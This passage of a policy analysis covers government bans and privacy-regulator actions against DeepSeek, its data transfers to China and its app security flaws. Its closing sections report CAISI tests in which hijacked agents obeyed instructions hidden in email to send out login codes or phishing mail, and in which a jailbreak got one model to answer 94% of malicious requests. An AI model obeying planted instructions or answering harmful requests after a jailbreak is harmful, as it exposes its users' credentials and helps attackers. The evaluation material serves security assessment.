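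Foster cited the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could obtain it without involving a court, through "extrajudicial directions" that are contrary to Australian law. The first reason would apply to many chatbot companies, but the second is more specific than most reasons given in the United States.

Most of Australia's states and territories followed the federal government in banning DeepSeek, according to iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*. For example, the South Australian Government (2025) told its agencies to remove DeepSeek, block it by technical means and instruct staff not to use it for any government work. Staff also may not post government information into it. Like NASA's rule, this would bar an official from pasting a memo into DeepSeek on a private phone, even though South Australia does not otherwise restrict personal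 devices.

Australian federal bodies may use DeepSeek only where necessary for national security or regulatory functions, including law enforcement. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* describes this exemption as tighter than the one in Australia's 2023 TikTok ban. South Australia also requires a time limit on each exemption.

In the state of Victoria, the government's *Administrative Guideline* allows exempt officials to use DeepSeek only on a separate device with no access to official information. They may enter only public information, should sign in with a generic email address such as a group mailbox, and must delete DeepSeek once the work is done. An investigator could use this setup to see how the chatbot answers questions about a company, but not to summarize a case file.

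Australian federal bodies had to report their compliance to Home Affairs (Packham, *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*, 2025). Western Australia gave its agencies until February 19 to report to the state's cybersecurity unit (WA Government, 2025). The US state of Virginia set its agencies a similar deadline. Victoria is more lenient and lets a public body depart from the state's guideline if the body's head explains why in writing to the state's top civil servant.

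Unlike Taiwan's rules, the Home Affairs ban did not cover private operators of critical infrastructure. Packham reported that the department gave them "strong encouragement" to take similar action but chose not to use its legal powers to force them.

### Open weights in Australia

South Australia and Victoria define DeepSeek's products in the same words, and both say they are following the federal direction, so the definition almost certainly comes from that direction. It covers everything that DeepSeek or a related company supplies "directly or indirectly". It excludes open-source language models if an agency runs them on a government system, takes suitable precautions and can inspect the "entire codebase".

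The inspection condition is awkward because a model's weights are numbers, not code. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and the software for running them, but not the data it used to train the model. R1 qualifies if "codebase" means only the software, but it fails, along with most other open models, if the term also includes training material. The drafters presumably meant the software, since the exemption would otherwise be nearly useless. But while an inspector can check the software for connections to China, they can't tell how the model will behave by reading billions of numbers.

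An agency that runs R1 in its own server room clearly meets the requirement to use "a government system." An agency that runs it on servers rented from a cloud company might not, although no text would reach DeepSeek in either case.

Macquarie University in Sydney told staff on government-funded projects to remove DeepSeek, but said it was exploring a secure version of DeepSeek's models on Microsoft's cloud. The university evidently thought the danger was in DeepSeek's own service.

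On October 22, 2025, Foster issued a broader direction that gave federal bodies until October 31 to remove everything on a central deny list. DeepSeek, TikTok and Kaspersky were the only entries the department had made public, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*. The article describes the DeepSeek entry as an AI product "built on DeepSeek's open-source large language model". This is probably loose wording for DeepSeek's chatbot. Read literally, it could include other companies' products, which would greatly extend the February ban.

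### The Czech warning and the Czech ban

On July 9, 2025, the Czech government banned DeepSeek from state administration. Separately, the country's National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) issued a warning about DeepSeek to organizations that run important computer systems. News reports tended to treat the two actions as one.

The Czech warning has legal force but is not a ban. Under Czech cybersecurity law, operators of critical infrastructure, essential services and other important systems must rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments and then take suitable measures of their own choosing. In *Prohibition of use of DeepSeek products*, for example, Charles University banned DeepSeek for work on its own devices and on private devices connected to its network.

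The Czech government's resolution requires ministries and other central bodies to ensure that the administrative bodies under them do not use DeepSeek's products in their duties. The ban applies to every state-owned device and covers the app, the website and the programming interface. Ministries and other central bodies had 30 days to comply, according to NÚKIB (2025), whose summary mentions no duty to report afterward.

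Neither measure applies to DeepSeek's open-source models if their full source code is public and an organization runs them locally, with no ability to communicate with DeepSeek's servers. The source code condition has the same ambiguity as Australia's. But a Czech ministry can verify the communication condition by disconnecting the server from the internet or checking that it never contacts DeepSeek. The warning also exempts security testing and research, whereas NÚKIB's summary of the resolution mentions only the exemption for local models.

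NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) explains its reasons at much greater length than any of the American notices. NÚKIB began with Chinese law, citing Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every citizen and organization to support national intelligence work and keep it secret. Rules from 2021 also require technology makers to report security flaws to a Chinese ministry within two days and forbid them to tell foreigners about the flaws. NÚKIB also pointed to DeepSeek's ties to the state, including Liang's attendance at a symposium hosted by China's premier.

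Another reason was particular to the Czech Republic, whose agencies had concluded that APT31, a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, had been attacking an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. NÚKIB therefore judged it "highly likely" that China would use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work. It also cited technical problems with the phone app, such as outdated encryption and some data sent unencrypted.

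NÚKIB also discussed censorship at some length, but said the subject was "beyond the justification for this warning". That helps to explain the exemption for local models, because running DeepSeek on a disconnected server avoids the risks from Chinese law and weak encryption but not censorship. NÚKIB left Czech agencies to handle censorship themselves, whereas officials in Tennessee and Alabama gave it as a reason for their bans.

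NÚKIB also included DeepSeek's programming interface in the warning, partly because people using another company's app may not know that it relies on DeepSeek. The agency reminded organizations that they must consider security requirements when choosing suppliers, and that doing so does not unlawfully restrict competition. A hospital could therefore turn down software that relies on DeepSeek's interface, even though the warning is not a purchasing ban.

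In 2018, the Czech government stopped using equipment from Huawei and ZTE after a similar warning, according to AP's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

### South Korea, the Netherlands, Belgium and others

In South Korea, individual ministries appear to have blocked DeepSeek separately, not under a single national order. Fortune (2025), citing the news agency Yonhap, reported on February 6 that the country had blocked DeepSeek on government devices, but other reports from that day describe blocks by some ministries. Ministry sources told Yonhap they were worried about how DeepSeek collected user data.

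The Dutch government prohibited civil servants from using DeepSeek's chatbot after the country's data protection authority warned that uploading personal data to it could break privacy law and send the data to China. The source, the OECD's *Netherlands bans DeepSeek AI chatbot for public officials* (2025), is an AI-written summary, so the exact terms of the ban are uncertain.

On September 11, 2025, Belgium's minister for government modernization, Vanessa Matz, adopted a preventive ban on DeepSeek in federal services. It took effect on December 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Belgium* (2025). Staff had to remove DeepSeek's applications from their devices. In June, an analysis had required federal services to list the AI tools they used. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek use halted across Belgian federal workplaces* reports that Matz acted after the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warned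 about data protection and the handling of sensitive information. The federal parliament had already blocked the chatbot on its own, according to Belga's *Belgian parliament blocks Chinese AI model DeepSeek*.

In late January 2025, India's finance ministry asked staff to avoid AI tools on office computers and devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The request resembled the US Navy's 2023 guidance more than Australia's ban.

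| Government | Date | Instrument | Scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's finance ministry | Late January 2025 | Advice to staff | AI tools, including ChatGPT, on office devices | Confidentiality of government data |
| Taiwan | January 31 and February 3, 2025 | Ministry warning, then a binding ban | Agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure | Chinese origin and possible data leaks; the premier added censorship and bias |
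| South Korean ministries | By February 6, 2025 | Blocks by individual ministries | The ministries' own devices | How DeepSeek collects user data |
| Netherlands | By February 6, 2025 | Binding ban | Civil servants | Privacy law, transfers to China and espionage |
| Canada | February 2025 | Restriction | Government devices | Security and data protection, according to NÚKIB |
| Belgium | Adopted September 11, in force December 1, 2025 | Binding circular from a minister | All federal government services | Data protection and sensitive information |

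NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories with measures against DeepSeek by April 4, 2025, including Denmark and Norway, but did not specify what measures those two had taken. The count includes Italy's privacy order as well as bans on official use. It also includes the United States because of bans by individual states.

NÚKIB argued that such a varied group of countries must have been responding to an objective risk and not just to a shared outlook. This argument is weaker than it looks because the ten measures are not independent findings. Governments follow one another's decisions and exchange intelligence, and NÚKIB itself relied partly on classified information from foreign partners.

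### China's reply

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded on February 6, 2025, to reporters' questions about restrictions in South Korea, Italy, Australia, the United States, India and Japan. He said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data "in an illegal manner" and never would, according to the Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025). He also said that China opposed attempts to "overstretch the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson* (2025).

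Foster and NÚKIB were mainly worried about what Chinese law allows or requires, so the risk would remain even if Guo's denial were entirely true. Their complaint did not depend on China having ordered anyone to break Chinese law. If an intelligence service asked DeepSeek for an official's chat history under the 2017 law, the request could be lawful in China and still conflict with Australian law.

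His charge about national security is harder to dismiss, because governments may have singled out one famous Chinese product rather than applied a general standard. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called its approach "country-agnostic", and Foster's reasons would fit any service whose home government can demand data without going through a court. But her direction names only DeepSeek, and Western Australia told its agencies that its position did not extend to other AI products. Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's chatbot would raise similar concerns about Chinese law, yet neither was among the public entries on the deny list in October 2025. As in Texas, an official could have switched from DeepSeek to another Chinese chatbot without breaking the ban.

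A more general Australian direction, issued in 2024, requires federal bodies to look for foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy and maintain technology. An agency considering a paid Chinese service would have to assess that risk. Like other purchasing rules, the direction does little about free apps.

Taiwan's ban applies a standing rule on dangerous products, so it is the hardest to criticize for singling out DeepSeek, but it is also the most openly based on nationality. The Czech measures name DeepSeek and its affiliates, although NÚKIB's arguments about Chinese law would apply to any company in China. NÚKIB later applied the same reasoning in a warning about all technology that transfers data to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or that people there can administer remotely. NÚKIB says the warning is not a direct ban, but organizations must also assess the risk from Kimi, another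 Chinese AI model.

The Belgian city of Ghent blocked DeepSeek and a non-Chinese chatbot, Elon Musk's Grok, on work devices and its secure network, citing ethical objections and security risks, according to The Brussels Times' *City of Ghent bans its staff from using Grok and Deepseek AI*.

Guo's argument about consistency was reasonable, at least in Australia. If he meant that security was a pretext for harming a Chinese company, his argument was weaker, because Australia and the Czech Republic both let their agencies run DeepSeek's models. A government trying to harm the company would have little reason to allow that.

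### Did any government relent, and did Washington follow?

None of these governments is publicly known to have lifted its restrictions on official use. DeepSeek's app became available to the public again in South Korea in April 2025, when a privacy dispute ended, but this did not require any ministry to remove its block. The Australian state of Queensland repealed its DeepSeek policy but kept the ban under a general rule, the Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025), which also replaced its TikTok policy. The rule forbids anything on a restrictions list, so the state can add products without writing a policy for each.

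Foreign bans had little visible influence on Washington. The Navy email, the Pentagon's block and the House notice all came before Taiwan's announcement. NASA acted on the same day as Taiwan, citing the location of DeepSeek's servers. Gottheimer and LaHood announced their bill two days after Australia's ban, but they modeled its text on the American TikTok law. American officials may have discussed DeepSeek privately with intelligence-sharing allies such as Australia and Canada, so the public record can't rule out influence.

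The evidence that US state bans influenced foreign governments is better than the evidence for the reverse. NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, cited the bans in Texas, Virginia and New York in support of its warning.

The treatment of open weights also suggests that American drafters were not copying foreign rules. Australia published a workable exemption for locally run models ten months before Congress passed Section 1532. The American law has no such exemption and relies on case-by-case waivers.

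## Why did privacy regulators limit the public's access to DeepSeek?

Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany restricted public access to DeepSeek because they concluded that it was breaking the law on personal data. A government can bar DeepSeek from office computers on suspicion, because it is only instructing its own staff, but a data protection authority has to name a rule that the company has broken. The authority directs its measures at the company, which can end the case by complying.

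Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so these cases concern DeepSeek's hosted service, which receives such information, and not its open weights. A firm that runs R1 on its own server is itself responsible for the data it enters.

### Italy

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two companies that run the chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, according to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025). It also asked what information they used to train their models and gave them 20 days to answer, QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported.

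DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, did not apply to it.

The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU that offers a service to people inside it. On January 30, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's app stores, but that the website still opened in Italy and people with accounts could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy and issued an order the same day.

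The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several violations. DeepSeek had failed to cooperate with the Garante and had no representative in the EU. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of people's data. The Garante also held that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's security requirements, but did not explain why in detail.

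Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened a fuller investigation. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante Privacy, 2025), announced that it "blocks DeepSeek", and most news reports used similar words. But the order did not require internet providers to block the website or app stores to remove the app, which DeepSeek had already withdrawn. The order could only work if DeepSeek turned Italian users away, and people who had installed the app reported that both it and the website kept working.

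Disobeying the order can lead to criminal penalties and fines. Under the GDPR, a fine can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Italy would struggle to collect it from a company with no European office.

The Garante had issued a similar order against ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access about a month later after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. The earlier order is evidence against the idea that Italy singled out a Chinese company. The case also shows how much the procedure depends on the company's willingness to cooperate.

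DeepSeek's case has not progressed in the same way. In July 2026 the Garante's president presented its annual report for 2025, which includes the DeepSeek order. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, an account of the report, mentions neither a fine nor an end to the restriction. The order has no expiry date, so it is presumably still in force.

### Italy's inquiry into false answers

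Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, made more progress with DeepSeek. In June 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can state falsehoods as fact. People who don't know this may rely on a wrong answer about their health or money.

The authority closed the inquiry in January 2026 without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings. This is a common way to settle Italian consumer cases.

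DeepSeek had told the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, that it did not operate in Italy, but it then promised in a settlement with the competition authority to inform Italian users better. If DeepSeek fully obeyed the Garante's order, hardly anyone in Italy would see the new warnings. The competition authority was not reviewing that order, and the settlement did not lift it.

### South Korea

DeepSeek cooperated much more in South Korea. Its app launched there on January 15, 2025, and the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, soon began an inquiry. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on February 10 and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law.

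The commission expected the corrections to take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service meanwhile "to prevent further concerns from spreading" (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek agreed. The app left the Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday, February 15, but people who already had it could keep using it. On the following Monday, the commission announced that users' data had reached ByteDance (Kwak, 2025).

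The fuller findings came on April 24. DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking or telling them. One of the Chinese companies was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance. It received details of users' devices and networks, as well as the text they typed into the chatbot.

The commission estimated that DeepSeek might have improperly transferred the information of about 1.5 million users, according to RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). This figure may count a daily user 30 times, although news reports often repeat it as a count of people. RFA gives its basis as roughly 50,000 daily users over one month, and 50,000 multiplied by 30 days is 1.5 million.

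DeepSeek had corrected several of the problems before the commission published its findings. The table draws on RFA and on Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

| What the commission found | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|
| It sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine | Said it used the cloud service to improve security and the user experience; stopped sending prompts on April 10 |
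| Users could not refuse to have their prompts used for training | Added an opt-out on March 17 |
| The privacy policy was only in Chinese and English, and left out required details | Submitted a new policy on March 28 and promised a Korean version |
| The policy stated that DeepSeek collected keystroke patterns | Said it had never collected them, and deleted the clause |
| It did not check the age of new users, despite claiming to exclude children under 14 | Added an age check |

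DeepSeek argued that Volcano Engine is a separate legal entity from ByteDance. The commission replied that a cloud provider, whoever owned it, did not need whole prompts for the purposes DeepSeek described.

North Dakota's claim that DeepSeek collects keystroke patterns was therefore a fair reading of the company's policy. DeepSeek said it wrote the keystroke clause while still designing the service and never acted on it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the commission checked this.

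The commission recommended that DeepSeek find a legal basis for transferring data abroad, delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine and publish its policy in Korean. The recommendation, which some reports call an order, would have the force of an order if DeepSeek accepted it within ten days. The company would then have 60 days to report on its progress.

The app returned to South Korea's app stores on April 28. Its new policy disclosed that it still sent data to three recipients in China and one in the United States, the same number as before, and told users that they could refuse the transfers, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. A commission official said that the commission had not yet verified the deletion of the old prompts.

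Nam Seok, head of investigations at South Korea's privacy commission, the PIPC, pointed out that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission. The commission had applied the same law more harshly to other companies. In July 2024 it fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won for passing customers' details to foreign sellers without disclosure, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. The PIPC says it also acted against a Korean company, Kakao Pay, for giving all its users' data to the Chinese payment service Alipay without consent.

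The end date of the DeepSeek case is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks it as concluded on November 27, 2025. But that was the date of the final round of a competition for good examples of public administration, which is weak evidence that anyone had confirmed the deletion.

The commission was still supervising DeepSeek in September 2026. On September 9 it recommended that DeepSeek improve how it handles privacy requests, and gave the same recommendation to OpenAI, Nike, Tesla's Korean arm and the Korean AI company Wrtn, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese, Tesla had answered in English, and Wrtn had not answered.

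### Germany and the rules on sending data to China

The German case depended on how well personal data is protected in China. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data outside the EU only if the data stays properly protected. This is simplest when the European Commission has decided that the destination country's laws protect data about as well as the EU's. The Commission has made such a decision for South Korea but not for China.

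When the EU hasn't recognized a country's data protection as adequate, a company sending personal data there usually signs a standard contract in which the recipient promises to protect it. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that companies relying on such contracts must also check whether local law would let the recipient keep that promise. A cloud provider in Beijing can promise to keep Germans' chats confidential, but its promise doesn't bind a Chinese intelligence service that demands them. On May 2, 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European data was adequately protected when its staff in China accessed it.

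Four days later, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from Germany, stop transferring users' data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these, and on June 27 Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She argued that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's, that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by companies there, and that Germans have no effective way to challenge that access in China.

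DeepSeek might reply that no "transfer" takes place under the GDPR. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national regulators, a transfer requires one organization to pass data to another, so a person who gives data directly to a foreign company is not making one. This may be why the Garante relied on the security rules instead. Kamp's case avoids the objection, at least in part, because she said that DeepSeek passes users' data to other companies in China that process it on DeepSeek's behalf.

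DeepSeek could also ask users for explicit consent, which the GDPR allows as a basis for sending data abroad. But European regulators treat consent as a narrow exception that doesn't cover a company's everyday operations. The fix that South Korea accepted would therefore probably not satisfy Berlin's privacy regulator.

Kamp went to the app stores because she had little direct power over DeepSeek, which had no office in the EU. She used the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets anyone notify an online platform of illegal content. The platform must examine the notice carefully and decide what to do, but it doesn't have to agree. A notice makes it harder for a platform to deny knowing about illegal content, and so to escape liability, only if the illegality is clear without detailed legal analysis. Deciding whether Chinese law makes a data protection contract ineffective requires such analysis.

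Google said it was reviewing the notice. There is no public sign that either store removed the app because of it, or that a German court has ruled on Kamp's argument. Even if both stores had complied, Germans could still have used DeepSeek's website.

### What the cases established

The Korean findings are the firmest, because the commission obtained documents about the transfers from DeepSeek, which admitted sending data to Volcano Engine, another Chinese company. For about a month, DeepSeek sent Korean users' prompts to Volcano Engine without telling the users. The Italian and German authorities established less about where data went. The Garante relied mostly on DeepSeek's privacy policy and its unhelpful reply, and Kamp on the company's failure to show that the data was safe. European law requires the company to show this, so both could act without proving that any data had leaked. None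 of the three authorities announced that it had found the Chinese government reading users' chats.

DeepSeek may also have passed on users' text after the Korean case. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that seven Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, had secretly relayed customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies, and DeepSeek had not commented publicly when Stan wrote. But China's internet regulator took the allegation seriously enough to question staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, another of the seven companies, as The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported. The regulator had not decided on any penalty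 by September 22. If the allegation is true, some users' requests went to an American company without their knowledge, and Chinese officials share other governments' concern about where DeepSeek sends users' data.

A regulator can make DeepSeek explain its data transfers and let users refuse them, but this does little for a government worried about espionage. Suppose that after April 2025 a Korean official reads DeepSeek's new privacy policy, accepts the transfer, and pastes a memo on troop housing into the app. If the memo contains no personal data, privacy law doesn't protect it. If it names a few soldiers, the official can't consent for them or for the defense ministry. China's intelligence law applies to the copy in China whether or not DeepSeek disclosed the transfer.

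Kamp's argument is the closest to the security concern because it is about what Chinese authorities can demand. Clearer notices would not limit those demands, so DeepSeek would probably have to keep Europeans' data out of China and out of reach of its staff there. Doing so would also help address the concerns in the memo, but it would not reassure a government that distrusts the model's answers.

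## How strong was the evidence behind the restrictions?

The evidence that DeepSeek's hosted service sends users' text to China is strong, because DeepSeek admits it. There is also good evidence that the company secured its app and servers badly in early 2025. Governments had much less evidence when they restricted the models themselves, and the best tests of those models appeared after most of the bans.

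### Data in China

DeepSeek's privacy policy is the best source on where user data goes, since the company had no reason to exaggerate. The version in force in early February 2025 was dated December 5, 2024, so officials could have read it before the first bans.

What Chinese officials could do with a memo pasted into the chatbot depends on Chinese law. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on China on April 16, 2025, is the fullest congressional statement of the case against the company. The committee cited four Chinese laws on cybersecurity, intelligence, data security and personal information, and wrote that they "compel companies to share data with state authorities". That describes the intelligence law well, but it is an odd description of the personal information law, which mainly limits what companies may do with people's data.

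Under these laws, Chinese authorities could demand an official's chats from DeepSeek. No public case shows that they have, but the lack of one is weak evidence that they haven't, because the intelligence law requires companies to keep such cooperation secret.

The committee's most striking claim, made in its summary, was that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data" to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, meaning China Mobile, the state-owned carrier that US regulators barred from the American market in 2019. The claim goes back to Feroot, a security company that found the link in code that runs when a user logs in to DeepSeek, as Fortune reported in February 2025. The code shows that the login page could contact China Mobile, but not how much data went there. The committee conceded further on that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed".

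The China Mobile link adds less evidence than it seems to, because DeepSeek already admits storing users' data in China, where the state owns the big telecommunications carriers. South Korea's finding that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate is better evidence of undisclosed sharing.

The amount of data DeepSeek collects is a poor reason to single it out. TechRadar's *DeepSeek is "a profound threat" to national security and privacy* cites research by the VPN company Surfshark that found Google's Gemini collects more personal data than DeepSeek does.

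### The open database and the iPhone app

Wiz, a cloud security company in New York, found an open DeepSeek database within minutes of starting to look for weaknesses. Wiz says its researchers first found about 30 internet addresses under DeepSeek's domain, most of which looked harmless, and then checked for unusual open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Two of these ports led to a database that required no password, and a standard command typed into a browser brought up a list of its contents. One table held more than a million log entries going back to January 6, 2025. The entries included users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems.

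An intruder could have read and changed the database. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, but for ethical reasons it did not test this.

Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said DeepSeek took the exposed database down "in less than an hour," according to The Jerusalem Post. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* gives the time as half an hour and adds that DeepSeek never replied to Wiz. Luttwak believed that others had found the database too, but he inferred this from how easy it was to find. The figure of a million counts lines in a log, and a single conversation can produce many of them, so it doesn't mean that a million people had their data exposed.

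The finding that DeepSeek left a database exposed is solid, since the company closed the database within an hour of learning of the problem. It is good evidence that DeepSeek was careless in January 2025, but a mistake fixed that quickly is a weak reason for a ban that lasts for years.

NowSecure, a Chicago company that tests mobile apps, published its analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app on February 6, 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The app sent registration and device data over the internet without encryption, and its developers had switched off the Apple safeguard that normally prevents this, according to iHLS's *DeepSeek Faces More Privacy Concerns*. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network could have read or altered that data. The data would have identified an official's phone but would not have revealed the text of the official's memo.

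Apostol (2025) explains in *DeepSeek iOS Mobile App Stores and Transmits Unencrypted User Data* that the app poorly protected even the data it did encrypt. It used Triple DES, an outdated method, with keys written into the app, so anyone who took the app apart could find them. It also reused the starting values that are supposed to make each encrypted message look different.

Outside checks support parts of this. The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) reports that the Canadian university's IT office confirmed the app sent data without protecting it in transit. NowSecure also found that the app sent data to Volcengine, the ByteDance cloud platform that later featured in the South Korean case. But NowSecure had not analyzed the Android app when it published its findings, and it sells this kind of testing, so the findings could bring it business.

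NowSecure's advice (2025) was narrower than many of the rules that followed. The company told organizations to remove DeepSeek's iPhone app, including from employees' own phones used for work. It suggested that they instead run DeepSeek's model on their own computers or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft.

### What officials could have known when they acted

The Navy sent its email on January 24, 2025, five days before Wiz published its finding and 13 days before NowSecure published its own. The table lists the main restrictions with the evidence that appeared at about the same time.

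| Date in 2025 | Restrictions | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 | Navy email | None, though the privacy policy was already public |
| January 28 | Blocks at the Pentagon and the Department of Agriculture | A test of censorship by Promptfoo |
| January 29 | None | Wiz on the open database |
| January 30 and 31 | House, NASA, Texas, Taiwan | Cisco's test of harmful requests |
| February 4 to 6 | Australia | Feroot on China Mobile; NowSecure on the iPhone app |
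| February 10 and 11 | Senate, New York, Virginia | None |
| April 16 | None | House committee report |
| September 30 | None | US government evaluation of three DeepSeek models |
| November 20 | None | CrowdStrike's test of code quality |
| December 18 | Section 1532 for the Pentagon | None |

Unless officials had private information, they can't have based the earliest restrictions on the security findings now cited for them, because those findings had not yet been published. The sender of the Navy email relied partly on the model's origin. That was enough reason to restrict the hosted service, since DeepSeek had already disclosed in its privacy policy where user data went. Virginia's governor cited the published findings when he acted on February 11.

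The House committee's report came too late for nearly all the state bans. StateTech had already counted 12 of them two days earlier.

### Do the risks remain when the model runs offline?

All the evidence so far concerns DeepSeek's hosted service and gives no reason to worry about a copy of R1 on a disconnected agency server. This is the main objection to rules that also cover open weights, such as Section 1532 and probably the Kansas law. The House committee went further and recommended banning federal purchases of all Chinese AI models and their use on government devices, although much of its evidence was about one company's app.

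Supporters of the broader rules reply that the flaws may be in the model's weights, in which case they would be present on any server that runs it. Early tests gave this argument some support. Fortune (2025) reported on January 29 that the security company Kela had got DeepSeek to produce instructions for making bombs and untraceable toxins. Cisco's test, which Virginia cited, also supported this argument. But a buyer choosing between models also needs to know how the alternatives do on the same tests.

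CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, made that comparison in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). CAISI's findings would therefore also apply to a copy that an agency runs itself.

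The table gives the main results. Some of the rates come from Ticong and from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's rate | American models' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent tries to send out login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| A hijacked agent sends phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% for the leading American model |
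| The model answers openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% |
| The model repeats misleading Communist Party narratives in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2% to 3% |
| The model repeats such narratives in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2% to 3% |

### Hijacking and harmful requests

The results on hijacking matter most for a government office. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading an inbox and sending replies, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in material it will read. For example, when an official asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, one message might tell the agent to forward the official's login codes to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on leading American models.

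CAISI staged these attacks in a simulated office, so no real credentials leaked. American models can be hijacked too. CAISI later reported on a large contest in which attackers hijacked every leading model at least once. An agency that gives an AI agent access to its email needs other protections whichever model it picks, but it would need them more with DeepSeek's 2025 models.

Running the weights locally does little to stop hijacking, because the attack arrives in the email. Cutting the server off from the internet helps, because a hijacked agent can't send login codes to a stranger without a connection. But the agent needs to reach the mail system to do the job the official wants done. If a model only summarizes memos on a disconnected machine, hijacking can do little more than produce a bad summary.

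The result on harmful requests is less relevant to restrictions on government use, although it looks worse. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of these requests when given a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into answering something it would normally refuse. That is a problem for society because criminals can use the model. But officials who want a memo summarized are not trying to extract malware, and deleting DeepSeek from a government server does not stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

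Of the four American models in the comparison, only gpt-oss has open weights, which makes it the natural substitute for DeepSeek at an agency that wants to run a model on its own server. But NIST's summary averages the American results and does not show how much of DeepSeek's deficit would remain against gpt-oss alone.

The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. It was a response to a White House instruction to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it by saying "American AI dominates". Representative LaHood cited it to support his bill to bar DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The political purpose doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the gaps on hijacking and jailbreaks are so large that a slanted choice of test questions is unlikely to explain them.

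### Political bias

Figures on political bias vary widely because testers measured different things. The House committee reported that DeepSeek's chatbot "alters or suppresses" answers in 85 percent of cases. That figure comes from Promptfoo and covers only topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, but the Taipei Times misreported it as applying to DeepSeek's responses in general.

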